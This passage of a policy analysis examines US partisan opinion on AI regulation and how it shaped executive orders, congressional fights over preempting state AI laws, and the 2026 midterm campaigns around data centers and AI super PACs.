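*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of party cues. In its experiment, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, or no statement, in late 2024. The politician had no party, so the experiment measures the effect of arguments rather than party cues. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement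 raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic and optimistic statements each had more effect on people who started out with the opposite view of the technology, so the arguments brought the two sides closer together.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that party labels could change people's answers about AI. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which party backed a hypothetical trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. The evidence on AI is weaker. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany were the most supportive of moderating AI systems' output, and attributed this partly to signals from party leaders. The study did not vary those signals, so shared values could explain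 the result equally well. The gap on preemption was wider when Demand Progress named the parties, but other wording also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of naming them.

### Judging a president and choosing a rule

A simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that party gaps widen when people judge the current government and narrow when they consider only a policy. The best test is to ask the same people both kinds of question, as *Trump and AI* did in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026. In that survey, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. When asked about their own priorities, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation.

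| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Harris would have regulated AI better | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | 18 |
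| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in government | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Very important for the US to lead in AI | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |

Republicans and Democrats differ by more than 60 points when asked to judge Trump by name, and by 13 to 22 points when asked about the government or the country. The AI Policy Institute found a 12-point gap on reviewing models before release, a question that involves no such judgment. That gap is almost as large as Pew's 13-point gap on confidence, so the size of Pew's gap is weak evidence of party loyalty. The reversal of Pew's gap when the presidency changed hands is better evidence.

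Mentioning Trump does not seem to be enough on its own to divide the parties' answers. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports a July 2024 poll on what a second Trump administration should do about AI. The parties differed little in at least some of their answers, and only 4% of all respondents wanted him to remove every regulation. Respondents were giving their own wishes for Trump to carry out, and he had no current record on AI for them to approve or reject.

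This explanation cannot account for the 20-point gap on leading the world in AI, since that question doesn't involve judging the government. It also implies that Republicans should now favor federal control of AI regulation more than Democrats do, but the polls conflict on that. In Politico's May poll, 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters wanted the federal government to set the rules. A few months earlier, Annenberg found the reverse, with 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanting the federal government to take the lead.

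Many Republicans approve of Trump as president without approving of his AI policy. In the September survey, 77% approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were unsure. Most Republicans wanted safety to come first, but more thought he prioritised innovation (42%) than safety (28%).

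## Has agreement among voters limited what politicians do?

Agreement among voters has probably helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. But it has not stopped presidents from changing federal policy by executive order, and it has not yet produced the safety rules that majorities of both parties say they want.

| Date | Step | Decided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | President | In force until January 2025 |
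| January 2025 | Trump's repeal of Biden's order | President | Took effect |
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Congress | Passed the House, removed by the Senate |
| Late 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | Congress | Dropped |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | President | Took effect |
| June 2026 | Order on voluntary review of new models | President | Took effect |
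| June–July 2026 | House bill pairing audits with preemption | Congress | Not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate draft pairing safety duties with preemption | Congress | Talks stalled |
| September 2026 | "Super intelligence" order and industry accord | President | Took effect |

Every step in the table that took effect was a president's doing, and every step that needed Congress failed or stalled.

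### Why orders are easier than laws

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks* (Groll and Vasquez, 2023) described it as an attempt to harness AI's capabilities while protecting Americans from its risks. Biden acted in line with the polls, but Congress, facing the same public, passed nothing comparable that year.

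Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. His party had promised the repeal in its platform, even though more than half of Republicans worried that the government would regulate AI too little. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

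Republican officials in general had not turned against AI rules. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among the Republicans. Local officials don't make federal policy, and the second survey was more than a year before the repeal. Still, the result suggests that the repeal reflected the views of Trump and the people around him more than those of Republican officeholders nationwide.

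A president can ignore public opinion more easily than Congress can because he can issue an executive order alone. A law usually needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Opponents can use unfavourable polls at any of these stages, and need to win at only one to stop the bill. Congress needs the same votes to reverse an order, and two-thirds majorities in both chambers if the president vetoes the bill. Members of Congress also vote on the record and usually want to be re-elected, whereas Trump cannot run for a third term.

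The drawback is that orders are weaker than laws. The next president can repeal them, and they cannot cancel a state law.

### Congress and the state AI laws

The moratorium is the best evidence that opinion can block a policy. House Republicans passed it in May 2025 as a few lines in a long budget bill. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known it was there and would have voted against the bill if she had. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

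Voters probably didn't change their minds between May and July, so opinion alone can't explain why the two chambers acted differently. Organised opponents had more time to act before the Senate vote. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had written to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, since the moratorium would have taken power from their states. Child-safety groups also campaigned against it.

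Republican senators were also divided. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. The deal would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some child-safety laws. She abandoned it after critics said the exemptions were too weak, then led the effort to remove the whole provision. The final vote overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost.

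Senate rules had helped the moratorium, because budget bills can pass with a simple majority and Republicans did not need any Democrats. But each provision has to concern the budget, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

Public opinion probably mattered by making it fairly safe for Republican governors and senators to oppose the moratorium. Those who objected were defying the party's leaders in Congress, but polls showed that more Republican voters opposed the moratorium than supported it.

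The second attempt is weaker evidence that agreement among voters limited politicians. In September 2025, Cruz published a plan to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation", which Roll Call (2025) expected to involve preempting state laws. Republicans then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but dropped it in December. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it on their own. Democratic voters heavily opposed preemption, so the 60-vote rule is enough to explain the failure, whatever Republican voters thought.

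Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, which had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. This is the clearest case of a president going ahead with a policy that was unpopular with voters and had failed in Congress, which had declined to block state laws twice in six months.

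Even so, the White House later made concessions. In March 2026, it asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, it also said states should keep their powers to protect children, prevent fraud and use zoning to decide where AI infrastructure goes. Opponents were best organised on child safety and data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI models. The exceptions therefore look like a response to political pressure, though they may also have been meant to win Democratic votes.

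### What moved policy in 2026

The White House rewrote its order on model review within about two weeks, which helps separate the influence of voters from that of industry. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for access to advanced models 90 days before release, and the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns about the draft's effect on the industry. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, which NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes as voluntary.

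Industry lobbying can explain the cut from 90 days to 30, but public opinion can't, since most people in both parties wanted review to be required. Lobbying doesn't explain why Trump signed an order at all, a step that *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated as a sharp change of course. The order concentrates on cybersecurity, so the most likely reason is fear of AI-enabled attacks. Public support for testing may have made the change easier.

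The administration kept to voluntary measures after that. On September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections, it announced another order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

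In Congress, supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models but not those on how people use them. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

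The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium, which had come with no federal safety rules. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed only two California laws that the draft would override: one on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated media. In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. The earlier defeats probably forced this bargain, because sponsors now knew they needed Democratic votes.

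The bargain still failed to win over most of the people it was meant for. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that trade unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July, the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory safety plans and independent checks. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new version an improvement but criticised the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

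Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws.

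Events explain the timing better than polls do. Majorities had favoured regulation since 2023, but the senators began serious talks only after AI agents carried out cyberattacks. LaCasse (2026) cites sources who said a resignation at the AI company Anthropic was the main motivation for the bill.

Companies then helped decide what happened to the unpublished text. Labs and advocacy groups were commenting on it, according to Semafor. According to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report, Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to a deal, but disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. The company wanted developers to be required to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek injunctions. General polls on "regulation" or "testing" give senators little guidance on details like these, which leaves companies and advocates more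 room to influence them.

### Why politicians can afford to wait

Large majorities have had limited effect mainly because AI has low salience, meaning that it matters less to voters than other issues do. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

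A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two issues. About 2% expected extinction and did put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, so they were hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. Some may not think politicians can do anything about it, and some may have chosen "likely" without thinking hard.

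AI may not remain a low priority for voters. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI.

Newer figures depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, collected several from the November midterms:

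| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centers crucial? | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai | Which issue mattered most? | 3% chose data centers |

People can rate every issue as important unless a poll asks them to name the single most important one. In NBC's poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

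TrueDot tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in data centers seeming unimportant to voters, but its sponsorship doesn't explain the 24-point difference because both halves took part in the same survey.

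### The midterms as a test

The 2026 campaign was not a good test because it was mostly about data centers, and a good test needs candidates who clearly disagree about AI rules and voters who know it. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) counted hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television ads featuring data centers. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

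Voters can oppose a data center without wanting the government to test AI models. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% named electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI. In another poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed having one in their own town.

Data centers also divide the parties more than most AI rules do. In the CBS News exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed one in their community. Lawmakers differ in the same way. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

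Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted mainly for Republican candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and treats this as a benefit to the party. But Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers in the first place. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the exit-poll figures would make Democrats 58% of the opponents, even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

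Voters behaved differently when they could decide on data centers directly. In early counts, they backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Lundry's fuller count is 46 of 47. The median vote for restrictions was about 77%, and some of the measures overturned decisions by local councils. These results are strong evidence that officials can lose when an unpopular policy is on the ballot without a party or candidate attached. But the places that voted were not typical. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures, and the total turnout across all of them was only about 260,000 votes.

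The type of measure also mattered. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers averaged 81% for restrictions, while five measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public hearing, averaged 51%. AI safety testing is also a procedure, so it might do less well on a ballot than in polls, though five small local votes are weak evidence for that.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues from exit polls that data centers were a top issue for a majority of voters. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it voters could see and reject. His view fits the rankings better, since corruption, living costs, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement all ranked well above data centers in NBC's poll. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also says many factors drove the Democrats'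 gains.

Newsweek suggests that Republicans lost their seats because they supported AI, since 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. But if most House Republicans are boosters, most of the losers would be too, even if supporting AI made no difference. The figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won.

### What the AI super PACs bought

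AI-linked super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and preemption, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

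In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost. These candidates came from both sides of the AI debate, so their party probably mattered more than their AI policy. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

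Campaign spending did not reliably help supporters of regulation either. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks seem to have doubted that AI would win votes. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Leading the Future's silence may mean that its position was unpopular. Public First's position was popular, so its silence suggests that it expected other subjects to persuade more voters.

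Spending can still influence politicians even if it doesn't change elections, because they may avoid a bill for fear of attracting millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The midterms should have made members of Congress less afraid of Leading the Future, which began the campaign with about $100 million and ended it with just over $20 million.

### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal AI standard. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators and 256 Democratic House members, with a few races undecided. But most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Republican voters' support for AI rules will therefore matter only if it persuades some Republican senators, and probably Trump as well. Democrats can hold hearings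 and issue subpoenas without Republican support, and WilmerHale expects them to use these powers to examine how the administration handles AI and how companies test their models before release.
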